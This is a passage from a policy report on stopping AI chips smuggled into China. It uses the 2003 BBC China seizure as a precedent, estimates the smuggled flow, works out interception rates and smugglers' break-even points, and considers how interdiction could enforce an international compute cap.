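Two senior CIA officers disagreed about whether the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) had contributed to the capture of the BBC China. Tenet wrote that the capture had "almost nothing to do with" the PSI. Stephen Kappes, who led the CIA's talks with Libya, called the PSI "the reason they were able to put that ship into harbor". They may have been thinking of different stages of the operation. The CIA found the ship through spying that had begun years before the PSI, while Kappes was talking about getting it into port. Tobey thinks the ship would almost certainly have been stopped without the PSI, but that having Germany and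 Italy as founding participants made stopping it easier.

The initiative's participants had published their principles only a month earlier. Those commitments may have saved some time in persuading two governments that were probably willing to help anyway. A similar initiative for AI chips might also save time once officials had found a shipment, but the BBC China case is not evidence that it would help them find one.

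### Did the seizure make Libya disarm?

On 19 December 2003, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear, chemical and longer-range missile programmes. Bolton later said that the seizure had played a major, perhaps decisive, part. The order of events in Tobey supports a weaker claim:

| Date in 2003 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Libya tells MI6 that it wants to "clear the air" about its weapons |
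| April to August | Three secret meetings in Europe; Libya does not agree to verification |
| Early September | Muammar Gadhafi, Libya's leader, tells Kappes that "visits" by experts might be acceptable, but sets no date |
| 3 or 4 October | The BBC China reaches Taranto |
| 7 October | A British intelligence officer tells the Libyans about the seizure |
| 19 to 29 October | American and British experts make a first visit; Libya conceals much of its nuclear work |
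| Late November | Kappes and his British colleague present more evidence |
| 1 to 12 December | On a second visit, Libya admits to a nuclear weapons programme |
| 19 December | Libya announces that it will disarm |

The process was already six months old when the seizure took place, so the seizure can't have started it. But Libya had avoided letting experts in throughout those six months, and twelve days after the British officer's visit, experts were in the country. It is hard to believe this was a coincidence. RUSI points out that the containers also let the two governments prove how much they knew without exposing all of their informants.

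Even then, Libya did not tell the whole truth in October, and it admitted to the weapons programme only after hearing more evidence. Gadhafi had other reasons to settle. He wanted foreign investment for Libya's oil industry and an end to the country's isolation, and he had just watched the United States overthrow the government of Iraq. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, gave most of the credit to Bush's threats against states that combined terrorism with such weapons (The Washington Times (2004)). Ereli said that one could argue the seizure had caused the decision, but that it was hard to be definite.

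Diplomats in Vienna said instead that Gadhafi himself told the CIA about the ship to show that he was sincere (Mail & Guardian's *Libya's nuclear deals shock inspectors* (2004)). If they were right, the seizure was a result of Libya's change of policy, not a cause of it. But on 7 October Libyan officials claimed that the people who arranged the shipment had not known about the talks, an excuse they would not have needed if their government had reported the ship itself. The CIA's informants are also enough to explain how it knew about the ship. However, most of the evidence against the diplomats' version comes from American and British officials, who had reasons to want the credit.

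The seizure could easily have ended the talks. Tobey thinks a leak would probably have embarrassed Gadhafi into withdrawing. Tenet was reluctant to publicise the operation, and the governments kept it secret until after Libya's announcement. Gadhafi's son Saif later said that this secrecy had convinced his father that the Americans did not mean to humiliate him.

The seizure probably brought the inspections forward and made it harder for Libya to get away with a partial confession. The loss of the parts seems to have mattered less than the evidence of how closely Libya was being watched.

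### Why it worked, and whether chips are different

The operation depended above all on informants among the sellers, through whom the CIA and MI6 knew the ship, the cargo and even the container numbers. Investigators in the chip cases have had informants too, such as the logistics company's representative in New Jersey and the anonymous caller in Singapore, but these people came forward on their own, sometimes long after the smuggling had begun. Planting agents in advance would be harder among chip smugglers, who work in many small groups and can form a new company in a few weeks. The method can also let goods through, as three of the Malaysian factory's four shipments had left before anyone acted.

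The agencies also had one identifiable ship and about a week to stop it. Officers looking for smuggled servers usually have much less time, because most go by air. The agents who stopped the A100s booked to Taipei had only two days, even though the chips were still in the United States.

In 2003 the owner and the port state both cooperated, and the flag state was not needed. Germany and Italy also agreed with the United States that Libya should not have centrifuges, which a treaty forbade it to use for weapons. For chips, the carrier may be the easiest party to persuade, because an airline gains little by protecting one customer's crate. Malaysia now has its own rule to enforce, but Singapore will not enforce American controls as such, and Hong Kong has no reason to help. A Chinese ship would be harder still to stop. In 1993 the United States accused the Chinese container ship Yinhe of carrying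 chemical weapons materials to Iran, and the ship's owner was unwilling to cooperate. Countries in the region refused to let it dock, and it waited at sea for 24 days. When Saudi and American inspectors finally searched it, they found none of the chemicals, so the American intelligence was wrong.

Centrifuge parts were specialised goods, but an officer who opens the box can identify an AI server much more easily. However, companies all over Southeast Asia buy AI servers legally, whereas very few people had an honest use for thousands of centrifuge casings. Libya also could not easily replace what it lost, because the Malaysian factory had made the parts as a single order and Tinner left the same month. A chip smuggler who loses a shipment can go back to a distributor under a different company name.

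Finally, Libya was a weak buyer. It was isolated, afraid of attack and already looking for a settlement, and it lacked the skilled people to assemble the parts into a working plant. The companies that buy smuggled servers in China can install them within days. Seizing chips also does not give Washington the same leverage over Beijing that it had over Libya, because Libya had broken a treaty and wanted forgiveness, while a Chinese company that buys a B300 has broken no international agreement.

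## How much of the smuggled flow is stopped

Even low estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China are several times larger than the known seizures. The estimates are very uncertain, since researchers have to infer the total from indictments, news reports, advertisements and trade statistics. Nobody can check what reached China the way inspectors did in Libya, where they could open crates after the country disarmed and see what had arrived despite the seizure at Taranto.

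### Estimates of the flow

The most widely quoted estimate is that 140,000 AI chips were smuggled in 2024. It comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The paper gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, values the 140,000 chips at $5 billion to $7 billion.

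CNAS used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and calculates a total, producing a spread of totals. The simulation gives most weight to a trade in which shell companies buy modest numbers of chips and pass them to vendors in China. Reporters had found about 70 vendors advertising online, so CNAS assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. In a mid-range case, 75 vendors each selling 130 chips a month would sell 117,000 a year, fairly close to the published median.

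Sales per vendor are the weak point of the estimate. In the news reports CNAS collected, the average vendor sold about 200 chips a year, which is the bottom of the assumed range. At that rate, 75 vendors would sell only 15,000 a year. CNAS assumed higher sales because the same reports described single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because bigger smugglers may have escaped reporters' notice. The assumption is reasonable, but it makes the median depend heavily on a judgement about sellers nobody had interviewed. CNAS also says it probably underestimated the difficulties smugglers face.

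The simulation gave only a 20 per cent chance that smugglers were also using real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia as fronts. In that scenario, each company ordered tens of thousands of chips and sent on 40 to 99 per cent of them. The Super Micro indictment has since described large direct orders of this kind, so CNAS may have given the method too little weight.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers everything smuggled up to the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, uses H100-equivalents, a unit that weights each chip by its speed, so that 400 older A100s count as 126. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. (ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter about China, uses the same unit but warns that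 it ignores memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is.)

Epoch AI estimated the flow in two ways. For exports, it added up the chips that indictments and journalists describe as diverted or missing, discounted allegations that may be false or overstated, and scaled up the result to allow for undetected smuggling. For sales in China, it multiplied the number of vendors by sales per vendor, as CNAS had done. The two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, but both calculations used some of the same press reports, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the sources were separate.

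Epoch AI also set its yearly figures beside the earlier ones, with 90 per cent ranges:

| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1,289,000) |

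Estimates of the total flow depend heavily on the allowance for unnoticed smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that the known cases contain about 25 per cent of all diverted chips, but that the share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. If 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total would be 1.3 million at a share of 10 per cent, 520,000 at 25 per cent, and about 160,000 at 80 per cent.

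Two disputed cases account for about nine-tenths of the roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents in the list of known diversions. Epoch AI counts 141,000 for the Super Micro case and 111,000 for Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, before any discount. For Super Micro, it assumes that at least half of the $2.5 billion in servers went to China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) provides some support for this assumption. The buyer was reportedly OBON, a Bangkok firm, and its servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when Thailand has only a few hundred.

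The Megaspeed figure is less certain. In late 2025 Nvidia audited the company and could not find about 50,000 of its 136,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses. Epoch AI considers it possible that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 went to China.

Later allegations would raise the estimate. Grunewald reports that two people who know Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, say she helped arrange shipments that took about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more than half of Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 combined. It is unclear how many of the 240,000 were Megaspeed's, and the company's purchases are also uncertain. According to a letter to Nvidia published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), they totaled nearly $12 billion between March 2024 and June 2025, while the 136,000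 chips in the other account were worth at least $4.6 billion.

Trade statistics offer a partly independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Smuggling would produce such a gap, because a smuggler has to hide servers from Malaysian customs but has much less reason to hide them from Chinese customs. Some lawful trade would also produce a gap. If a Malaysian factory makes a server and sends it through Hong Kong, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong.

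C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that traces illicit trade, found 50 shipments diverted to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, or about $268,000 each, roughly the price of one server. C4ADS counted only chips that the records explicitly mentioned, so its total is a poor measure of the size of the trade. But the records suggest that some smugglers got restricted chips through without hiding what they were.

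### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia has long played down smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that the company called it "a drop in the bucket" after an Israeli security firm identified 32 of the B300s. According to Gizmodo, Nvidia also said it had seen no evidence of "phantom data centers" that smugglers build to deceive inspectors and then dismantle, and called such smuggling far-fetched. Prosecutors in Manhattan and Keelung have described similar schemes, in which smugglers staged sites for inspectors while the servers went to China.

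Nvidia also argues that smuggled chips are of little use. In July 2025, after reports that $1 billion worth had entered China, it called data centres built with them a "losing proposition" (KrASIA's *Nvidia disavows support for smuggled chips*). It repeated the phrase after the Super Micro indictment, according to Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026). Jensen Huang told shareholders in June 2026 that such data centres would fail because their owners could not get support or repairs (The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026)).

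A lack of repairs may shorten a server's working life, but it doesn't change how many servers were smuggled. Buyers who pay well above the American price evidently expect the servers to work.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. "A drop in the bucket" could be a fair description in the context of Nvidia's worldwide business, but China's share is the one that matters for controls aimed at China. None of these statements includes a competing estimate, although Nvidia's sales records put it in a better position than outside researchers to make one. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to play down smuggling, since evidence of diversion strengthens the case for restricting its sales.

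### From seizures to an interception rate

Publicly known seizures in 2025, mostly from Operation Gatekeeper, probably amount to fewer than 2,000 accelerators. If another 280,000 reached China that year, as Epoch AI's median estimate implies, the authorities stopped less than 1 per cent of the chips that smugglers tried to deliver. If 110,000 got through, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the authorities stopped less than 2 per cent.

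Agencies may not announce everything they stop, and some investigations are still open. US authorities have subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness in continuing criminal inquiries, according to AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026). Even if the true number of chips seized in 2025 were 20,000, ten times the known figure, the interception rate would be only about 7 per cent.

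The seizures in Taiwan and Malaysia add about 1,260 accelerators for 2026, but there is no comparable estimate of that year's smuggled flow. For scale, the two Malaysian seizures were worth less than 1 per cent of the $3.2 billion gap in Malaysia's trade data for 2024 and 2025.

Taiwan's far higher figure of 43 per cent, or 56 servers out of 130, covers a single scheme that investigators had already found. Suppose ten groups each try to smuggle 130 servers, and the authorities notice only one group and stop 56 of its servers. The public record would show an interception rate of 43 per cent, because the other nine groups would appear in no indictment. The true rate would be 56 out of 1,300, or 4.3 per cent.

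Combining the known cases still gives a rate that depends on which schemes have come to light. If the 900 to 1,800 servers that allegedly reached China in three weeks of the Super Micro scheme were added to Taiwan's 130, the combined rate would fall from 43 per cent to between 3 and 5 per cent.

Epoch AI points out that detection is easier than interception, because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments. Agents detained roughly a tenth of the chips Hsu obtained. If investigators eventually detect a quarter of all smuggled chips, and stopped a tenth of those in time, they intercepted 2.5 per cent of the total.

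Enforcement also prevents some smuggling that interception rates can't measure. When a manufacturer refuses an order, there is no shipment to intercept, and some traders presumably stay out of the business because they fear prison.

### The smuggler's break-even point

Losing a few per cent of the goods would matter little to a smuggler. Suppose a consignment costs 1 to buy and sells in China for 1 + *m*, where *m* is the markup, and the authorities seize it with probability *p*. The smuggler always pays 1, but receives 1 + *m* only if the goods arrive. The average profit is therefore (1 − *p*)(1 + *m*) − 1, which is positive as long as *p* is below *m*/(1 + *m*).

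| Reported price | Markup | Break-even loss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 chips bought for $180 million and resold for $230 million | 28 per cent | 22 per cent |
| 1.5 times the manufacturer's price, the low end of Epoch AI's usual range | 50 per cent | 33 per cent |
| Double the price, the high end of that range and close to the Taiwanese case | 100 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Five times the American price, among the highest asked for B300 servers in 2026 | 400 per cent | 80 per cent |

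The formula can also be used to make a rough inference about smugglers' losses. Traders who regularly lost more than the break-even share would go out of business, so a low markup implies low losses. CNAS concluded from press reports that smuggled chips in 2024 were not substantially more expensive than chips bought legally in the United States. If the markup was 10 per cent, traders could not have kept losing more than 9 per cent of their chips. They may have had a larger margin because they bought at wholesale prices, but the method is useful because it doesn't depend on an estimate of the total flow. A high markup doesn't imply high losses, since a shortage alone can raise the price.

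The simple model leaves out many of the risks and costs a real smuggler faces. A seizure can lead to prison or end all future deals with a supplier. Delays tie up money while the chips lose value to newer models. The smuggler must also pay middlemen and bribes even when the goods arrive. If these costs add up to a fraction *c* of the purchase price, the break-even loss rate falls to (*m* − *c*)/(1 + *m*). For a smuggler who sells at twice the purchase price but has extra costs of 30 per cent, the rate falls from 50 per cent to 35.

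The calculation also uses averages. A large network can make up for one lost consignment with profits from the next, while a small trader who borrowed to buy a single load may be ruined. Successful enforcement also partly offsets its own effect, because it makes chips scarcer in China, which raises the markup and therefore the loss rate at which the remaining smugglers can still profit.

### A buyer who does not care about cost

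Some buyers want the chips for their own use and would pay almost anything, so the break-even point is irrelevant to them. If a share *p* of the chips is lost, they need to order, on average, 1/(1 − *p*) times the number they want to receive.

| Share stopped | Servers to order for each one delivered |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.11 |
| 43 per cent, as in the Taiwanese case | 1.76 |
| 75 per cent | 4 |
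| 90 per cent | 10 |

Even at the Taiwanese rate, a determined buyer could, on average, get everything it needed by ordering about three-quarters more. If each consignment faces the same independent risk, a buyer who needs 50 equal consignments would have to send about 88 for 50 to arrive on average. Sending 88 would still leave a substantial chance of falling short, and the buyer would have to send just over 100 to be 95 per cent sure of receiving 50.

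In practice the risks to different consignments are connected, because one informant can expose a whole network and the same distributor may have sold every consignment. A buyer can reduce this risk by using several unconnected groups. Larger orders also attract more attention, and suppliers may not have enough servers to replace those lost. These limits matter more as *p* rises, because finding ten times as many servers is much harder than finding 1.76 times as many. The limits would matter most for a secret project under a compute cap, whose backers might not care about the price.

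### Officers, checks and cargo

Raising the interception rate would take more officers or better information. BIS had a total budget of $191 million in fiscal 2025, according to CNAS, and about $55 million a year for export enforcement. The White House asked for $313 million in total for fiscal 2026, and Congress provided about $235 million. The money has to cover every kind of controlled export, including goods that Russia wants for its war in Ukraine. CNAS estimated that three smuggling operations reported in 2024 made about $140 million in profit, more than twice the enforcement budget.

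In mid-2025 BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The bureau reportedly had only two in-house Mandarin speakers in May 2024. In the United States, it has had roughly 150 special agents in recent years. It has typically made between 1,000 and 1,500 end-use checks a year worldwide, on goods of all kinds. If a tenth of 1,500 checks concerned AI servers, inspectors would make about three such visits a week.

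Customs services have far more staff but open very little cargo. They are commonly estimated to physically inspect fewer than 2 per cent of the world's sea containers. American officers scan about 5 per cent of the containers that arrive by sea. Both figures reflect checks on imports more than checks on goods that are leaving or in transit, as smuggled servers usually are.

Air freight gets more screening, but mainly for explosives, so screeners have no reason to stop a server. Since 2021, international rules have required airlines to carry only screened cargo or cargo from an approved secure shipper. Few figures are available on the share of outgoing air cargo that customs officers open.

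If officers opened 2 per cent of all crates at random and recognised every server they saw, a smuggler would lose 2 per cent of the servers, far below any break-even point in the table. If better selection made crates containing servers ten times as likely to be opened as other crates, the loss rate would be 20 per cent. That would almost wipe out the profit on a 28 per cent markup, but smugglers who would otherwise double their money would still make a large profit.

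Smuggled servers are hard to pick out for inspection because they make up so little of the cargo. Epoch AI's median estimate of 280,000 smuggled chips for 2025 corresponds to 35,000 eight-chip servers, or just under 100 a day. If each weighed as much as a packed B300 server, a day's shipments would total 13 to 20 tonnes, roughly a thousandth of the cargo that Hong Kong's airport alone handles daily.

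For this reason, paying for tips might do more than inspecting shipments. CNAS wants Congress to reward people who report violations with 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for financial fraud. A $100 million penalty would earn an informant at least $10 million, which could tempt a warehouse manager, a freight clerk or even one of the smugglers. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, proposes that only preapproved logistics companies carry the chips, with digital waybills to make document fraud harder. That would help with chips leaving a legitimate seller, but less with chips that a dishonest buyer repacks later.

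### What cocaine interdiction suggests

The United States has spent decades trying to stop cocaine at sea, using ships, aircraft, informants and boarding agreements with many governments. The Coast Guard measures its results by its removal rate, the share of the estimated cocaine flow on non-commercial vessels that its crews seize or that smugglers throw overboard or destroy. In the mid-2010s the rate was about 7 to 15 per cent a year. The government's wider goal was to remove 40 per cent of the cocaine moving through the region by 2015.

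Worldwide figures give a much higher seizure rate for cocaine, but they overstate it because dealers dilute the drug and the production figure is for pure cocaine. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime put production at about 3,700 tonnes in 2023 and seizures at nearly 2,300 tonnes, or about 60 per cent. Despite these seizures, production rose by about a third that year. Cocaine sells for at least ten times as much in the United States or Europe as in Colombia, and at a tenfold price the break-even loss rate is 90 per cent.

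Chip smuggling is in some ways easier to disrupt than cocaine trafficking. Replacing a lost server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the very few companies that supply accelerators can refuse to sell, whereas coca farmers can plant more. Investigators can also use a server's serial number to trace it to the first buyer.

Cocaine is illegal almost everywhere, so police in the destination country look for it too, whereas smuggled servers are much safer from seizure once they reach China. Cocaine also gets used up, so traffickers have to take the same risks again to resupply users, while a server that gets through can run for years. If officers stop a tenth of the servers every year, the other nine-tenths keep adding to China's computing power.

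Epoch AI considers fraud a closer comparison than drug smuggling, because chip smugglers rely on fake companies and papers. It assumes that a quarter of the diversion has been detected, based on detection rates of about 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. But a tax authority that discovers a fraud years later can often still recover the money, while American officers cannot recover servers from a data centre in China.

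## What interdiction could do under a compute cap

China has never accepted the US export ban, but if it joined an international compute cap, its own officials would have to look for undeclared chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such an agreement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It aims to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it can be done safely. They acknowledge that the political will to adopt it does not exist yet.

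Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. Members would ban training runs of more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform, and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The draft would also control where AI chips may be and how they move, because inspectors cannot count the calculations in a data centre they haven't found.

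### Draft rules for moving chips

The draft's strictest rules apply to a "covered chip cluster", any group of chips with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s. Each country would have 120 days to bring its covered clusters into declared facilities. It would also submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days.

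Two eight-chip H100 servers, with 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, are exactly at the limit, and three exceed it. A single eight-chip B300 server has about 2,000 gigabytes or more, so it would be a covered cluster by itself. Owners could not avoid the rule by linking servers in different buildings, because chips networked to work together also count as one cluster.

Under the draft agreement, a country that planned to move AI chips, even within its own borders, would have to notify the technical body at least 14 days ahead and wait for approval. Inspectors could watch the move. For a shipment abroad, both governments would coordinate with the technical body on the route, custody and receipt. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction, so nobody could hide working chips by reporting them as scrap. The draft presumes approval for sales between members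 and denial for sales to non-members.

Inspectors would track AI chips from the factories that make the processors and their memory until the finished chips were installed in a declared facility. If inspectors could not track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban the production of new AI chips altogether if smuggling proved impossible to prevent.

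These rules would make a customs officer's job simpler because every lawful shipment would have an approval on file. An officer who found B300 servers without one would not need to work out who was going to use them. The draft's articles on chip transfers also give inspectors access to transport hubs. But they do not specify who may seize an unapproved shipment or under which law, so members would have to settle that themselves.

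The proposals lawmakers advanced in 2026 were national. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes three American bills. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines, and the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be tracked. All three aim to limit China's access to computing power, whereas a cap would limit every member's access. China's reaction was accordingly hostile, as Chow (2026) reported in July in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

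### From two servers to 12,500

The usefulness of interdiction would depend on how many chips a secret project needs. A project that needs 100,000 chips would have to smuggle 12,500 servers, at eight chips a server. That would take 174 consignments of 72 servers, the number that Malaysian customs seized in June 2026, or 417 consignments of 30, the number seized in October. A project that needs 16 chips would have to smuggle two servers, which could travel in a van.

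The table compares projects of different sizes. It assumes that the accelerators are H100s running at half their peak speed, as Scher and colleagues assume in their 16-chip example, and that each consignment has an independent 2 per cent chance of being found by officers.

| Accelerators | Servers | Consignments | Chance that officers find at least one | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
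| 16 | 2 | 1 | 2 per cent | 2 years |
| 240 | 30 | 1 | 2 per cent | 7 weeks |
| 1,000 | 125 | 2 to 5 | 4 to 10 per cent | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 1,250 | 18 to 42 | 30 to 57 per cent | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 12,500 | 174 to 417 | At least 97 per cent | 3 hours |

If officers find 2 per cent of the consignments for a 100,000-chip project, the project still gets 98 per cent of its chips, but the officers will almost certainly learn that someone is smuggling on a large scale. That knowledge has limited value under today's controls, because the chips are already in a country that will not return them. Under a compute cap, it could lead to an inspection of the destination, possibly before the project has enough chips to start.

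Two things could undermine this. First, if a single bribed customs broker protected every consignment, the risks would not be independent, and several hundred shipments could pass as easily as one. Second, a seizure exposes the project only if investigators can trace the buyer. Malaysian customs linked five smuggling attempts to one syndicate but did not publicly name a buyer for any of them.

Interdiction would be much less likely to stop small projects. A thousand H100s could exceed the draft's training limit in 12 days, and there would be at least a 90 per cent chance that officers missed every consignment of them. One load the size of October's seizure in Malaysia would be enough for a prohibited seven-week training run.

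The number of chips a project needs also falls over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project that takes 1,000 chips today would take about 110 in two years. This is partly why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on more efficient training.

Interdiction is therefore much better at exposing one very large cluster than at enforcing a threshold of 16 chips. But very large clusters are also the easiest to find without interdiction. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to locate and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Seizures and searches on the ground therefore both work worst against small clusters.

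A higher cap would make officers' task easier. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, 1,000 H100s would take over three years to reach it and 10,000 would take about four months, so anyone trying to break the cap quickly would need dozens of shipments. But a higher cap also permits more powerful AI. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system.

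### What would become easier

Very few companies can make advanced accelerators. TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three companies dominate the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need. Inspectors at a few factories could record most new chips before smugglers could buy them. The 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent by letting inspectors weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles leaving former missile factories.

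Even in a concentrated industry, chipmakers can be deceived. Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Under the draft, the technical body would have to approve each transfer and inspectors could follow the chips to their destination, so TSMC would not have to judge such a customer alone. These checks would help if the inspectors were independent of the seller, unlike the insiders who allegedly staged the site visit in the Keelung case.

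Serial numbers would also be more useful. Today they identify only a smuggled server's first buyer, which may be a shell company that no longer exists. A register updated every 90 days would list a recent declared holder for each chip, and that holder's government would have to explain how the chip left. The register would not help anyone find a chip that stayed hidden, and officers would need equipment to read the electronic serial numbers.

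Large clusters need a lot of power, which gives inspectors another way to find them. Nvidia lists a B300 server at 14.5 kilowatts, so 12,500 servers would draw about 180 megawatts before cooling. A project could build its own power station, but that would be visible too. Power use would not reveal a cluster just above the draft's limit, because two servers need 29 kilowatts, less than many rapid chargers for electric cars.

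The largest change would be that Chinese and Hong Kong customs could help by inspecting arriving cargo. Taiwan could follow the same rules through an arrangement like the one under which it accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most of the smugglers' current customers could also buy chips legally. A Chinese internet company that wanted accelerators for permitted work would have no reason to pay double for smuggled ones. Officers would then have fewer smuggled shipments to find, though a larger share might be for prohibited projects.

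A government that was secretly breaking the cap would tell its customs service to let the chips through. The draft tries to address this by letting the United States and China each use their own intelligence services to verify compliance. Other members could still stop the cargo on the way, and interdiction would matter most in such a case.

### What would remain difficult

Hospitals, banks and internet companies would continue to buy accelerators for lawful uses, and smugglers could hide chips among those orders. Advance approval of shipments would help officers tell lawful chips from smuggled ones. If members moved five million accelerators a year in consignments the size of Malaysia's two seizures, the technical body would process only about 24 to 57 approvals a day. Officers would still have to find smuggled servers whose papers described them as something else.

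If the agreement limited chip production, as the draft allows, smuggled chips might become much more expensive, and smugglers could then afford to lose more of them. High prices would also tempt people who work in declared data centres to steal chips. But some buyers could no longer afford smuggled chips, and governments could offer informants larger rewards. None of this would deter a state that was willing to pay any price for the chips.

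Interdiction can do nothing about chips that have already arrived. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If owners hid 1 per cent of that total when the agreement began, those 220,000 H100-equivalents could equip two projects of 100,000 chips without anyone smuggling another server.

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They disagree with people who think existing chips matter less each year because new ones soon outnumber them. They would use sales records, power data, interviews and surprise inspections to find existing chips. Hidden chips eventually wear out or become obsolete, but a cheat could use them for several years first. Tighter customs checks will not make up for a failed search.

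Airport officers also cannot intercept chips made and used in China, because those chips never have to cross a border. China already has an emerging supply chain for AI chips. Inspectors would have to be at the factories, and members would have to control the machines used there. Those machines are easier to police than servers because they are fewer, much larger and made by a handful of companies. The MATCH Act is meant to use this advantage by restricting what the Dutch company ASML and Tokyo Electron can sell and service. According to Faisal, partner countries would have 150 days to align their own controls. Under a cap, China would presumably ask for something in return for accepting limits on its factories.

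Finally, a company can rent accelerators over the internet without moving any chips. The American rule of November 2026 requires data centres to check who directly or indirectly owns their customers, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Under the draft agreement, inspectors would instead monitor what the chips in each declared data centre were doing, wherever the customer was. This seems better, because a domestic customer can break a training limit just as easily as a foreign one. Interdiction would still support this monitoring, which achieves little if people can fill undeclared data centres with smuggled chips.

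### A PSI for chips

The PSI relies on each participant's existing law, and laws on chips vary widely between countries. An arrangement that helped enforce a cap would need firmer commitments.

Interdiction under a compute cap would first need a defined list of goods. This should be easier than defining the PSI's "related materials", because the US and Malaysian rules already define AI chips by their performance. The list should include loose accelerators and baseboards as well as complete servers, since Hsu and others shipped these components separately. It should probably also cover high-bandwidth memory and unfinished processors, because smugglers could otherwise move the parts and assemble them later. Someone would have to revise the list as ordinary computers became faster.

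Each participant would then need a matching offence in its own law. The simplest would be moving listed goods without the coalition's approval. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the buyer was Chinese or was building a weapon, or that a supplier had been deceived. If one transit country had no such offence, smugglers would have a reason to route goods through it, as the Keelung group benefited from the gap in Taiwan's export law.

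Sharing intelligence would be harder, because no government wants to give every foreign customs service a list of its data centres. The technical body could keep the register private and answer a narrow question, such as whether a chip with a given serial number is approved to be on today's flight from Taipei to Kuala Lumpur. An officer needs only a yes or no. The service would have to run day and night, because a cargo aircraft may be on the ground for only a few hours.

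While waiting for the answer, officers would need the power to hold the goods, including goods only passing through a free trade zone. Under the draft's 14-day rule, an honest shipper would already have approval when the cargo landed, so a lack of approval could justify a short detention, perhaps three days, without other evidence. A longer detention should require a reason that the owner could challenge in court.

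Participants could consent in advance to other members boarding ships under their flag, or agree that no reply within a few hours counts as consent, as some flag states have done with the United States. This would close only a small gap, since most servers travel by air. Airlines could do more by accepting only cargo whose shippers agree to inspection. Coalition inspectors would also need standing permission to enter cargo terminals, because applying for visas would give smugglers advance warning.

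Some wrongful stops would be inevitable, and owners should receive compensation for them. The law of the sea already provides for this when a warship boards a foreign vessel on suspicions that prove unfounded. The amounts could be modest. If a $600,000 server loses a third of its value in a year, a week's delay costs about $4,000 per server, or less than $300,000 for a consignment of 72. A common fund could pay such claims, which would make small transit countries more willing to act on another country's tip. Requiring the country that supplied the tip to repay the fund would also discourage it from using tips to harass its rivals' companies.

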